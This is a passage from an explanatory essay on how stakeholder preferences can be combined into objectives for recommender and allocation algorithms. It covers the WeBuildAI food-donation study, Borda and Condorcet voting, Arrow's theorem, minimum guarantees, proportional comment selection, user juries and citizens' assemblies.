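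In one question from the second study, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Responses split 53% to 47%. When asked repeatedly, individuals gave their own more common answer only 86% of the time on average, compared with more than 99% on questions where almost everyone agreed.

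Even a model that correctly predicted everyone's usual answer to the controversial question would therefore be wrong about 14% of the time. People were less consistent on questions they found difficult and took longer to answer. Some of this inconsistency is probably noise, which more questions would average out. But Boerstler and colleagues found that models trained on different sessions with the same person made significantly different predictions, so people may sometimes have changed how they decided. The charities near the top of a list are often similar, so people may be least consistent on the comparisons that matter most.

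Other changes look more like learning. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) includes an interview with someone who worked on a resource allocation system. A participant might start by caring only about access to nearby resources, then wonder, while comparing pairs, whether poverty and income should count too, since other people might care about them. By the end, many participants had very different priorities from when they started. A model trained on all their answers would mix the views they had given up with the ones they now held. WeBuildAI avoided some of this by letting people retrain their models on new comparisons.

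### Adding up the rankings

Some evidence supports modelling people individually. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), models of individuals predicted kidney-allocation choices better than group models did in two datasets. But individual models produce a separate ranking for each person, and a donation can go to only one charity, so the rankings have to be combined.

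WeBuildAI combines the rankings with the *Borda rule*. If there are m options, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. The option with the most points across all voters comes first. Lee and colleagues give an example in which one voter ranks three options a, b, c and a second voter ranks them b, c, a.

| Option | Points from voter 1 | Points from voter 2 | Total |
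|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The final order is b, a, c. In the food system, the voters are the participants' models, and some stakeholder groups' votes count more than others'.

The researchers chose the Borda rule partly because the models make mistakes. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, report that the food models predicted about 90% of pairwise choices correctly. They looked for a voting rule that would usually give the same result with predicted rankings as with people's true ones. They proved that the Borda rule does this when the options' true average scores are far enough apart, and that the chance of putting two such options in the wrong order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Rules that follow the majority on each pair of options don't have this guarantee.

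Suppose 100 people rank 40 charities. Fifty-five of them put charity P first and Q second, and the other 45 put Q first and P last. P wins a direct majority vote by 55 to 45. Neighbours in a ranking are easy to mix up, so suppose the models predicting these rankings wrongly swap P and Q for 11 of the 55. They are unlikely to make that mistake for the other 45, who rank the two far apart. Q now wins the majority vote by 56 to 44. Under the Borda rule, Q leads by 3,845 points to 2,145 with the true rankings and by 3,856 to 2,134 with the mistaken ones, so the errors hardly matter. But the Borda rule puts Q first even when the predictions are perfect, although most people prefer P, and its robustness to errors doesn't settle whether that is the right result.

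The software shows a dispatcher the top twelve charities, with each one's Borda score, its average rank in each stakeholder group and the factors on which it stands out. The dispatcher makes the final choice. Nearly all participants liked this arrangement, because a dispatcher may have information the software lacks, for example that someone at a certain charity loves peaches and bakes pies with them.

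The individual models were also useful before anyone combined them. Employees learned from them that some staff had been favouring mid-sized charities and others large ones. The volunteers' models varied widely, and some gave the charities' needs as much weight as travel time, although staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. One employee suspected that the service had mostly been hearing from the volunteers who complained.

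### The results on past donations

Lee and colleagues tested the combined rule on records of 1,760 donations made between March and August 2018. For each donation, the software picked from the charities that accepted that type of food and were open for long enough. The researchers compared its choices with the dispatchers' actual choices and, for some measures, with random selection.

| | Combined rule | Dispatchers | Random choice |
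|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 = equal, 100 = one charity gets everything) | 42 | 68 | 32 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 21.6% | 18.3% | – |
| Median distance | 5.5 miles | 6.15 miles | – |

The less-served half of the charities received about 20% of the donations under the combined rule, compared with about 5% under the dispatchers. Food also went to poorer areas and travelled a slightly shorter distance, so in this test the service didn't have to drive farther to distribute food more fairly. Dispatchers had been working from memory under time pressure, which left room to improve both fairness and distance.

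These results come from a simulation, which probably makes the software look better than it is. Real dispatchers had to deal with charities that turned down donations or didn't answer the phone and volunteers who refused drives, none of which could happen in the simulation.

The test also can't show how much of the improvement came from participation. Any software that checked every open charity would avoid the dispatchers' habit of returning to familiar ones, and random choice spread donations more evenly than the combined rule. The higher poverty rate is better evidence that participants' values had an effect, since they all prioritized poorer areas. But the researchers didn't compare the rule with a simple formula written by staff alone, which might have done about as well.

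Participants said the process made them see the software and the organization as fairer, although one donor's confidence came partly from getting to know the researchers. One volunteer trusted the organization less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to the factors she considered most important.

### What the food service used later

In 2019, Min Kyung Lee, the lead author of *WeBuildAI*, and colleagues described deployment as their next step. In 2024, Food Rescue Hero, a software platform used by organizations such as 412 Food Rescue, introduced a feature called Suggested Nonprofits. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces the feature back to research with Lee.

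The feature removes charities that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest, favoring those that are close to the donor or haven't received a donation for a while. The dispatcher still decides which charity gets the food. Food Rescue Hero describes no models of individual stakeholders and no vote. The ranking leaves out food insecurity because data on it is patchy across the areas the platform covers.

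The two remaining factors, distance and time since the last donation, closely match the two that staff weighted most heavily in 2019. Donors, charities and volunteers gave roughly equal weight to nearly all the factors, including poverty and income. The rule that reached dispatchers therefore looks more like the staff's view than the one all four groups built together. The missing data is enough to explain this, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to overrule the other three groups.

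The feature may well have helped. In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge, the platform's director of partner success, reports that the quarter of sites that had received the fewest deliveries have doubled their deliveries since the launch. There is no comparison group, though, and sites selected for unusually low numbers would tend to improve somewhat anyway.

Advocates of participation still cite the original project. *The Right to AI* (2025) lists it among projects suggesting that community involvement can align an algorithm's output with local values. The project is good evidence that people without technical training can build models they recognize as their own, but it doesn't show that an organization will keep using those models after the researchers leave.

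### When people reject the options

A pairwise comparison forces people to choose between two options that someone else has written. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, argue that this can keep people from saying what they most want to say. Their example is school assignment in San Francisco, where families ranked the city's public schools and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy as many of their preferences as possible. The school board hoped for more diverse classrooms and fairer access, but segregation worsened, and in 2018 the board voted to redesign the system.

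The algorithm could only assign children to schools that already existed. A family without a car might rank a nearby school first because no bus went to a better one. The African American Parent Advisory Council wanted the district to create strong programmes in neighbourhoods that lacked them, so that children wouldn't have to leave their communities for a good education. Parents couldn't express that demand by ranking existing schools. The district gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools, and most of those eligible got their first choice, but many still went to under-served schools. Robertson and Salehi argue that the schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every family had got its first choice.

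They also doubt that people have fixed preferences that can simply be collected. Parents relied on friends and online groups to judge schools, and well-off white parents tended to favour the few schools their peers considered best. Parents who had struggled to make a list often later defended it as the only true reflection of their child's interests.

This criticism applies less to the food project than to the school system. Robertson and Salehi themselves cite the project as a way of letting people influence a system's settings as well as its output, and they accept that collecting preferences can build trust where participants have fairly equal power. Participants who wrote explicit rules could ignore a factor, set a cut-off or describe an exception, which they could not do by choosing between two charities. In the interviews, people could also raise factors that nobody had thought of.

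But the interviews only affected the rule if the researchers added a factor to the list, and a factor had to be common and have reliable data to be added. Suppose a charity worker had said that her clients needed fresh vegetables more than another carload of bread, or that the service should buy refrigerators for small pantries. An interviewer could write this down, but no weight on travel time or poverty could represent it, so someone who controlled the budget would have to act on it.

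The ranking rule still has a purpose, because when a shop calls with food that will soon expire, someone has to choose among the existing charities. But an organization may wrongly treat a well-designed vote on that choice as consultation about everything else. A feed could have the same problem if users compare thousands of pairs of posts but never get to say that they want fewer posts, or local reporting that nobody is producing.

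*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective decisions come up repeatedly while a machine-learning system is being built, and that social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, can be used to analyse all of them. In Pittsburgh, these decisions would include the researchers' choice of factors as well as the final ranking.

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes a different kind of influence. Contributors supply separate models that work together as one system, so any contributor can withdraw their model or restrict its uses. WeBuildAI's individual models could in principle work this way too. This influence is still only potential, because the researchers assembled and ran the 2026 system themselves, and they state that it doesn't implement collective governance.

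### From charities to posts

Computing power is the most obvious obstacle to using this method for a large feed, but it may be the easiest to overcome. The food software took about five seconds per donation to apply 23 models to at most 380 charities. If a social network applied a separate model for each of a million users to 1,000 candidate posts, it would need a billion scores every time someone opened the app. Kahng and colleagues describe an earlier self-driving car project that faced this problem, with 1.3 million voters and split-second decisions. Its researchers compressed all the individual models into one, possibly losing significant accuracy. A platform could also use a panel of 23 people and calculate only 23,000 scores, but it would then have to justify letting them decide for everyone.

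The factors are a bigger difficulty. Participants in Pittsburgh could understand all eight factors, but Lee and colleagues say that systems with hundreds of features, or with more complex features, will need new techniques. Many of a recommender's inputs are predictions, and few people have a considered opinion about how much a 0.1% chance that a user will copy a link should count. Participants could compare whole posts instead, but then the software would have to infer which qualities influenced their choices.

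A feed is also different for each viewer. Participants in the food project all judged where a donation would do the most good. Someone comparing two posts might be judging which one they would enjoy, which one a stranger should see, or which would be better for public debate. These answers could conflict, so the platform would have to specify which question it was asking.

Each donation goes to one charity, but a feed shows many posts together, so a platform would still have to adjust the ranked list for variety. The food system spread donations over time by counting the weeks since a charity's last delivery. A music service could similarly count the weeks since it last recommended an artist to new listeners. It would have no equivalent of the dispatcher, though, since nobody checks each feed before it appears.

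Participants in Pittsburgh mostly wanted the same things. Distance was among the top three factors in every stakeholder group's average model, and every participant favoured poorer areas. They disagreed mainly about how much each factor should count. Lee and colleagues didn't test the method on people with polarized opinions, and they suggest that such groups might need public deliberation as well as a vote.

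## Combining conflicting judgments into one objective

Stakeholders in a social feed may agree on much less than the Pittsburgh participants did, in which case the rule for combining their judgments can determine the outcome.

Suppose five jurors are choosing among three settings for a feed's ranking formula. Setting E gives the most weight to engagement, P gives the most weight to public-interest content such as local news, and B balances the two. Three jurors rank them E, B, P and the other two rank them B, P, E. The Borda rule gives 2 points to each juror's first choice, 1 to the second and 0 to the third.

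| Setting | Points from three jurors | Points from two jurors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| P | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B wins. If the company had left out P, E would have beaten B by 3 votes to 2 without any juror changing their mind. P affects the result, even though nobody ranked it first and all five jurors prefer B to it, because two jurors placed it between B and E. This gave B a two-point lead over E on their ballots instead of a one-point lead.

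Adding an option can also change the winner. If the company adds a slightly worse version of E, which every juror ranks just below E, then E wins by 11 points to B's 9. Whoever chooses the options can therefore decide the result without voting. Someone has to choose a short list, because a formula with ten weights and three possible levels each has 59,049 settings, far too many for anyone to rank. Stray and colleagues count the choice of what people vote on among the value judgments that voting theory can't settle for designers.

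In a vote over complete settings, jurors only have to rank the options, without thinking about weights. Whom the vote favours depends on the voting rule. Condorcet methods choose the option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one. Here that is E, whether or not P is among the options. The Borda rule chooses B, which nobody ranks last. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), a paper on job matching, describes a similar difference, in which Condorcet methods favour majority winners while Borda also tends to favour more niche objectives.

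### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. His theorem covers rules that take rankings of three or more options from at least two people and produce a ranking for the group. It sets these conditions:

- The rule works for any rankings people submit and always produces a consistent order. If it puts E above B and B above P, it must put E above P.
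- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's.

No rule can satisfy all of these conditions. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which applies the theorem to benchmarks for AI models, calls independence the most demanding. The Borda rule violates it, because removing P reversed the order of E and B. Majority votes on each pair satisfy independence but don't always give a consistent order. If three jurors rank the settings E-B-P, B-P-E and P-E-B, then E beats B, B beats P and P beats E, each by 2 to 1.

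Pairwise majorities can still give a consistent order despite the theorem, as they do among the original five jurors, whose order is E, B, P. With an odd number of jurors, the order is always consistent if preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the settings lie on a line, here from most engagement to least, and each juror likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The juror who ranks P first, E second and B last doesn't fit this pattern, because they prefer both extremes to the middle. Single-peaked preferences are plausible when one weight is in dispute, but less so when the settings differ in several ways.

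The theorem still allows some rules to be better than others. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) uses it to justify asking which properties a rule preserves instead of looking for a single best rule. A platform worried about manipulated menus could keep independence and give up another property. It could also collect more information than rankings, in which case the theorem would no longer apply.

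### Scores that people can compare

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose the jurors instead score each setting from 0 to 10. The three who prefer E give it 10, B 9 and P 0, while the other two give B 10, P 7 and E 0. B beats E by 47 points to 30, and removing P changes neither total. But jurors with the same rankings could give scores that make E win. If the three give E 10, B 1 and P 0, and the two give B 10, P 9 and E 8, E beats B by 46 to 23.

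Adding people's scores makes sense only if a point means about the same thing for everyone, and there is no agreed way to check that. Some people use the whole scale, while others stay near the middle. A musician whose rent depends on the result and a listener mildly annoyed by unfamiliar songs could both write 10. Since the 1930s, many economists have treated comparisons between people's satisfaction as value judgments rather than measurements. But almost everyone would agree that losing an income is worse than skipping a song, and it would be strange for a platform to ignore that difference just because it can't measure it exactly.

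A common fix is to rescale each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. This builds in a judgment that the musician and the listener have equal stakes. It also brings back the menu problem. With P available, B beats E by 4.7 points to 3 on the first set of scores. Without P, B becomes the worst option for three jurors, so their scores for it fall to 0 and E wins by 3 to 2.

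Scores also reward exaggeration. If the three jurors who slightly prefer E had given B a 0 instead of a 9, E would have won by 30 to 20. Ranking doesn't prevent this kind of tactic, since the same three could have won the Borda vote for E by dishonestly ranking P above B.

### Weighted sums and values without a common scale

A weighted sum of metrics works like a sum of jurors' scores, except that people must say how much a point on one metric is worth in points on another. If a music service rates three settings from 0 to 10 on listeners' satisfaction and on exposure for new artists, for example, people must say how many points of satisfaction a point of exposure is worth.

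| Setting | Listeners | New artists | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener-first | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Artist-first | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

No pair of weights selects the middle setting. If the weights add up to 1, the middle setting always scores 4, and at least one of the others scores 5 or more. A weighted sum therefore favours the largest total gain, even if someone gets almost nothing. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) gives an example from services that match people. Two people strongly want to meet a third, who likes them equally, but one of the two is slightly keener. If the system maximizes total satisfaction, that slight difference can decide who gets the better chance every time.

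All three music settings are *Pareto efficient*, which means that no alternative would make one group better off without making another worse off. A setting that scored 3 for both groups would not be efficient, because the middle setting is better for both. Checking for efficiency is worthwhile because, as Stray and colleagues point out, a recommender can sometimes serve one group of users better without harming another. But efficiency gives no reason to choose scores of 9 and 1 over 1 and 9. Burke and colleagues mention rating each system by its distance from the set of efficient ones, which also leaves the choice open because every efficient system is at distance zero.

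Some people would object to the weights themselves because they hold that certain values are *incommensurable*, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. One argument for this starts with someone who can't say which of two feeds is better, one with excellent local reporting or one that keeps her in touch with distant friends. If the feeds were exactly equal in value, adding one good local story to the first should make it better than the second. She might well still be undecided, which suggests that the feeds were never equal and that she isn't comparing amounts of the same thing.

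The usual reply is that any ranking already implies a trade-off. A feed that puts a friend's photo above a report on the city council gives up some of one value for some of the other, whether or not anyone wrote down a weight. That is true, but the weight implied by the ranking doesn't necessarily measure anything about the values themselves. A platform can accept both points by presenting its weight as a decision that people may contest, not as an estimate of how valuable local news is.

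### Minimum guarantees

People who refuse to trade one value off against another may prefer to set a limit. Stray and colleagues suggest that a system may need to encode rights that other people's preferences can't override, so that no amount of enjoyment for others would justify revealing someone's illness.

The same approach works for metrics. Stakeholders choose which groups or values to protect and set a minimum score for each. If the music service requires at least 3 for both listeners and artists, only the middle setting passes. If it requires 5, no setting passes, and if it requires 1, they all pass and the service needs another rule to choose between them. Guarantees favour the groups that someone thought to name, but only up to the minimum. Some trade-offs remain, since a stricter minimum usually leaves someone else worse off.

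The *maximin* rule picks the option whose worst-off group does best, which is again the middle setting. It needs no threshold, but it does need scores that are comparable between groups, and it can let a tiny difference for one group outweigh everything else. It would pick the middle setting over one that scored 3.9 for listeners and 9 for artists. Multiplying the scores is less extreme and would pick the new setting, whose product is about 35, compared with 16 for the middle setting.

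*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) compared maximin, product-based rules and several others on two problems outside recommendation. In the first, which used real loan records, the system could grant each applicant the loan, grant a smaller one or refuse. The stakeholders were a bank, an applicant and a regulator. The second used data from a trial of home visits to infants, with 25 facts about each child and family. Its stakeholders were a healthcare provider, a policy maker and a parent.

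In the loan case, methods that relied only on predictions tended to be more accurate, while rules that balanced the three parties did better on fairness and recommended a wider range of actions. Making the parties more self-interested increased the conflict between performance and fairness. Better prediction models didn't clearly change how the balancing rules compared with the others, which fits the view that these disputes aren't mainly about missing data. But no bank, applicant or parent took part. The researchers wrote the preferences themselves, added random noise and assumed that everyone was honest, so the tests show how the rules behave but not which one real stakeholders would accept.

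The framework also doesn't establish which rule is best in general. Its user gives weights to metrics such as accuracy and fairness, and the software picks the rule with the highest weighted score, so the argument about weights recurs in choosing the rule. The menu problem recurs too. *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei), a workshop version of the same work, rescales each metric using the best and worst results among the candidate rules, so adding a rule that nobody would choose could change which of the others wins.

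### Dividing several places between groups

A recommender with several places to fill can give some to each group. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, give the example of 60 people who approve of one set of ten items and 40 who approve of a different ten. Suppose these items are comments under a news story, and the site has room for ten. Suppose also that there are ten milder comments, all of which appeal to the same 30 people in the larger group and 20 in the smaller one.

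| Rule | Comments chosen | Readers who approve of none |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 10 from the larger group's set | 40 |
| Agreement across groups | 10 mild ones | 50 |
| Proportional representation | 6 from the larger group's set, 4 from the smaller group's | 0 |

*Proportional representation* gives each group a share of the places that roughly matches its size. The groups emerge from which comments people approve of, so nobody has to declare a political identity. A group gets its share if it is large enough and its members agree on something, even if its views are hostile. Small or scattered groups may get nothing.

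Rewarding *cross-group agreement*, often called bridging, requires dividing people into groups as well as collecting their approvals. The platform either asks people which group they belong to or infers it from their past behaviour. A simple version scores each comment by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. X uses a form of bridging to select user-written fact-checks for posts. Earlier research cited by Revel and colleagues found that comments with this kind of support tend to be less toxic and more informative. The method favours people near the middle, and its results depend on the choice of groups. Revel and colleagues imagine a site for fans of two rival basketball teams where only posts about a player who had been on both teams succeed.

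One compromise that has been tested lets a platform pick the highest-scoring comments by whatever measure it likes, provided that the selection meets a condition called *justified representation*. If n people vote and there are k places, then in every group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same comment, at least one person must approve of something in the selection. With 100 readers and ten places, the condition covers any such group of ten or more.

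In theory, the condition can reduce the bridging score of a ten-comment selection to as little as a tenth of what it could otherwise be. The loss is much smaller when opinion falls into a few groups. If the platform selects eight comments and everyone belongs to one of two groups, each with a comment that all its members like, the platform always keeps at least 75% of the score.

The researchers, mostly at Meta, then selected eight comments for each of ten questions about campus protests. The data came from two sessions of about 300 participants each on Remesh, a platform for large online discussions.

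| Comments chosen by | Participants who approve of none, without the condition | With the condition | Best possible score divided by score with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Agreement across left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Software that rates the text for qualities such as respect and reasoning | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

Representation improved a lot. The loss in score was small, partly because one or two comments were always enough to meet the condition, which left the other places free. The condition is weak for the same reason. In the example with 60 and 40 readers, nine comments for the larger group and one for the smaller would satisfy it.

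Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared this condition with a stricter one that requires each selected opinion to represent about the same number of participants. They also tested selection by approvals, by bridging and by diversity, and a new method that adds diversity to the stricter condition. They used six questions from the same Remesh data, with 105 to 307 participants each, and focused on the two most controversial.

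No method was best at everything. When selecting two or three opinions, the new method usually left the fewest people unrepresented. Choosing the most approved opinions did about as badly as choosing at random, or worse, probably because the most popular opinions often appeal to the same people. Bridging found the opinions with the broadest support and always represented more people than choosing the most approved opinions, but it usually did worse than the methods designed for representation. When selecting more opinions, choosing for diversity sometimes beat the two existing representation methods.

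The new method's diversity requirement may have less effect than its name suggests, because the method treats two opinions as near-duplicates even if 80% of participants voted differently on them. The Remesh results also call for some caution, because each participant saw only a few opinions and a model predicted most of the votes. Hafid and colleagues checked this with 174 groups of five people in the UK who had voted on every opinion, and found a similar pattern. In those groups, popularity did best when only one opinion could be chosen. This follows from the definition, since the most approved opinion leaves the fewest people without one they approve of, though the paper calls it unexpected.

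That result matters for setting an objective because a ranking weight is more like a single place than eight. It is one number, so three jurors who want E and two who want B can't each have their share of it. But a recommender produces many lists, so groups can take turns. *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (Aird, Štefancová, Burke and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a software agent represents each fairness concern and tracks how well recent recommendations have served it. When a user arrives, the system selects agents whose concerns have been poorly served, and it can also favour those that suit the user's tastes. It then combines their rankings with the ordinary personalized one.

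One test used 110,371 ratings from 4,005 people who lend small sums online. Three agents promoted loans above $5,000, loans to countries that rarely receive funding and loans in neglected sectors, each using a different definition of fairness. The Borda rule improved fairness least but preserved accuracy somewhat better than a rule that counts head-to-head wins. A method that added a fixed bonus to the predicted scores of protected loans did best, passing 0.9 on a combined fairness index from 0 to 1 with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Scores probably helped because, unlike rankings, they show when a user likes two loans almost equally, so the system can swap them with little loss of accuracy. But the agents also expressed their preferences differently under the bonus method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using scores.

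Giving only the most neglected agent a say, whatever the user's tastes, produced very fair results but reduced accuracy more. Results also differed between the loan data and a second dataset of film ratings. Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) note in *Fair Agents* that nobody has yet compared voting rules systematically across domains and stakeholder groups. Aird and colleagues chose the fairness targets themselves, including the requirement that 20% of recommended loans come from neglected sectors, though borrowers in those sectors might have asked for 40% and lenders for none.

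## How user juries and citizens' assemblies reach a verdict

A platform can convene a panel of the people affected to set fairness targets, instead of leaving that to researchers. It can ask the panel either about a case, such as whether one particular post should appear lower in the feed, or for a rule, such as what the feed should favour in general.

User juries on platforms work much like court juries, deciding individual cases under rules that somebody else wrote. Citizens' juries, despite their name, are closer to small legislatures because they recommend rules for future cases. Jurors judging a post can finish in minutes and see exactly what they are deciding about, but their verdict settles only that post. A rule applies to every post, though people who agree on its wording may disagree about how it applies to the next one.

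### Five stages of a user jury

In 2020, Fan and Zhang proposed "digital juries" of users for content moderation and divided the process into five stages. The platform selects jurors, instructs them, presents the case, brings them to a joint decision and enforces it.

Fan and Zhang tried two versions of a jury with 82 jurors in groups of six. In one, each juror rated how toxic the content was and recommended a penalty without seeing anyone else's answer. In the other, jurors discussed the case in a chatroom for at least four minutes, and could then keep talking and change their votes for as long as they liked. Participants also saw a version without a jury, in which the platform announced and explained its decision.

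Participants thought the juries were fairer and more legitimate than the platform acting alone, but no more effective. The version without a jury was the least popular among 55% of them. Those who preferred it mentioned speed and the expertise of paid moderators and algorithms. Participants thought the process showed more care when jurors discussed their decision than when they voted blind. Some wanted the platform to enforce the verdicts, while others wanted it to treat them as recommendations. Participants gave all these ratings just after taking part. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) found that survey respondents rated expert panels as more legitimate than juries, but that agreeing with the decision mattered more to them than who had made it.

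*Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation* (Micek and Solovey, 2024) looked at what juries would do to a feed, which ratings of the process don't show. The study passed political posts from Reddit through juries and showed the results to other users. The jurors were politically engaged Reddit users, sorted into five liberal and five conservative juries of two to five people without being told about the sorting. Political communities online tend to be partisan, so a jury drawn from one would be too.

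Each case was a post with up to ten comments. Jurors rated every item for toxicity and could hide it, delete it, report it to the authorities or ban its author. They had six minutes to discuss the case by text chat and vote, and any action had to be unanimous. If they disagreed, the post stayed up.

The liberal juries removed 6 posts and the conservative juries removed 2. Reddit's moderators had removed 76 and 72 from the same two collections.

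The unanimity rule probably explains some of this gap. Suppose each of five jurors has a 70% chance of favouring removal. Before any discussion, a majority will want removal 84% of the time, but all five will want it only 17% of the time. One juror liked the rule because it kept scores from creeping upwards, while another complained that people wouldn't change their minds and juries deadlocked.

But disagreement can't be the whole explanation, since the juries unanimously rated more than 90% of items as harmless. Time pressure may have contributed, because jurors had only about 33 seconds per item for a post with ten comments. The software recorded unrated items as harmless, with no action taken, so a jury that ran out of time looked the same in the data as one that found nothing wrong. The researchers had also left out the most toxic posts to protect participants, and five jurors said the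 cases were easy. Eight of the 30 jurors who completed the final survey wanted clearer rules.

The comparison with Reddit is also slightly uneven. Only 70 of the posts that each side's juries judged had faced moderation on Reddit, so a few of the removed posts probably never went before a jury, though too few to change the overall picture. The counts don't show who was right, because a post removed under one community's rules may be acceptable under a general definition of harm.

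In the second phase, 24 other people read the resulting feeds for two weeks. Micek and Solovey found no significant effect on users' political positions or on their feelings about the other party. On a combined measure of willingness to mix socially with the other side, people who saw the jury's feed became slightly less polarized on average, while those who saw the moderators' feed became slightly more polarized. Most of the decrease came from three conservatives whose scores varied widely. The study was too small to show whether juries affect polarization.

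### Whether a jury would decide the same way again

Users can't learn what a platform allows if the same jury would treat two similar posts differently. A jury's consistency is hard to test directly, because jurors who meet again may remember what they decided and stick to it. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, changed the pseudonyms that jurors saw for one another, so the researchers could reconvene the same group on a similar case without its members realizing they had met before.

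Hu and colleagues found that juries were as consistent as individuals, though they had expected early comments to push a group in different directions on different occasions. According to a summary of the study by the legal publisher JD Supra, the researchers ran 259 trials with 1,403 participants, and groups repeated their earlier decision about 63% of the time. When the researchers combined the votes of people who had never talked to one another, the result was the same only about 46% of the time.

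Discussion made juries more consistent partly by strengthening the majority's initial view. To see how this could work, suppose five jurors split 3 to 2 in favour of removing a post, and each has a 20% chance of voting the other way on the next similar post. The majority verdict will then be the same only about 65% of the time. If discussion first persuades all five to favour removal, and each still has a 20% chance of switching, the majority verdict will be the same 94% of the time.

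Juries that are stable in this way can still disagree with one another. If users are evenly divided, two juries drawn from them will start with opposite majorities half the time. Each could then reach a unanimous verdict and repeat it when asked again, even if the two verdicts conflict. Hu and colleagues measured whether a jury repeats its own verdict, but a platform with thousands of juries also needs to know whether different juries reach the same one. It could find out by sending some posts to several juries.

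### User juries at work

Chinese platforms already use juries on a large scale, mostly without discussion. Sina Weibo, a microblogging service, and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, both have users vote blind on moderation cases. Yu (2025) interviewed 15 of these jurors. Many acted from a sense of civic duty, but the work could also become entertainment, or a small unpaid task done in the hope of a later reward. Yu thinks the system's democratic legitimacy is limited because it copies the form of a legal jury but leaves out parts of the procedure, including deliberation.

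The delivery and review service Meituan uses juries to settle disputes between customers and restaurants. When a restaurant appeals against a bad review, users vote on whether the review should appear on the restaurant's page. If more than 11 people vote, a simple majority decides. Sixth Tone describes a widely followed case in which a restaurant had added sliced carrots to a dish against the customer's wishes.

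Jurors may side with people like themselves. Kwan, Yang and Zhang studied user juries on an online marketplace and estimated in a simulation that this bias affected no more than 2% of outcomes. Making panels bigger was an inefficient remedy, perhaps because a large panel can be biased in the same direction as a small one. Changing how the platform assigns cases to jurors as votes come in looked more promising.

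All of these juries moderated content, and none set a ranking objective or chose the weights in a formula. Juries are also too slow to rank a feed directly, because a recommender needs a score for every candidate post. Micek and Solovey's ten juries sat for two hours each and handled 210 cases, or about ten an hour. At that rate, a million posts would take about 95,000 hours, and Facebook's users publish billions of posts a day. Blind votes are faster, and researchers have trained models to imitate jurors, but a platform could also ask a panel for a rule instead of a verdict on each post.

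### Asking a panel for a rule

Modern citizens' juries date from the 1970s, when two people developed the idea independently. In West Germany, the sociologist Peter Dienel set up "planning cells", groups of about 25 randomly chosen residents who took time off work to study a local planning problem. In Minnesota, the political scientist Ned Crosby designed a panel that heard witnesses, as a court does, and advised on public policy. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) reports that an OECD database listed 733 panels of this general type by 2023. Their subjects have included climate policy, transport and water charges.

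In 2021 the technologist Aviv Ovadya adapted the citizens' assembly for companies in the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy*. "What should recommendation engines reward?" is one of the questions it lists for such an assembly. The worked example is about political advertising on Facebook, and it has six steps:

1. The company pays a fixed sum to an independent organizer and sets the question, such as which political adverts Facebook should allow in the United States.
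2. Before anyone meets, the company makes a commitment. It can promise to carry out every recommendation that wins more than, say, 70% of the vote, to explain in detail why it is rejecting any that wins more than 50%, or both.
3. The organizer invites politicians, campaign groups, academics and the company's own decision-makers to argue for the policies they prefer.
4. Every user in the country can join a pool from which the organizer will draw about 100 members. The pool might also include non-users whom the decision affects.
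5. After the lottery, members spend one to three weekends learning about the issue and at least one more deliberating. They can call further experts and write their own proposals, and they finish by voting on each proposal.
6. The company does what it promised in the second step.

The whole process could take less than three months. The second step matters most for a company's ranking formula because the company has to make its promise before it knows what the assembly will want. After making that promise, the company would find it much harder to say that the results were one input among many.

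An assembly that votes on each proposal separately can approve proposals that conflict, because space in a feed is limited. Suppose that a feed of fixed length contains only local news, friends' posts, entertainment and posts from businesses. The assembly votes on four proposals. The first is to show more local news, and the other three are to show no less of each of the other kinds. Every member realizes that the four cannot all be met and votes against exactly one. If 25 of the 100 members reject each proposal, all four pass with 75%, and the company has promised four things it cannot do together.

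A higher threshold would prevent this result. With only three kinds of content and three such proposals, the 70% threshold would be high enough, since average support could be at most 67%. An assembly could also vote on complete packages, but then whoever writes the packages influences the result by choosing the options. Good facilitators would probably notice a conflict among four proposals but might miss one among forty.

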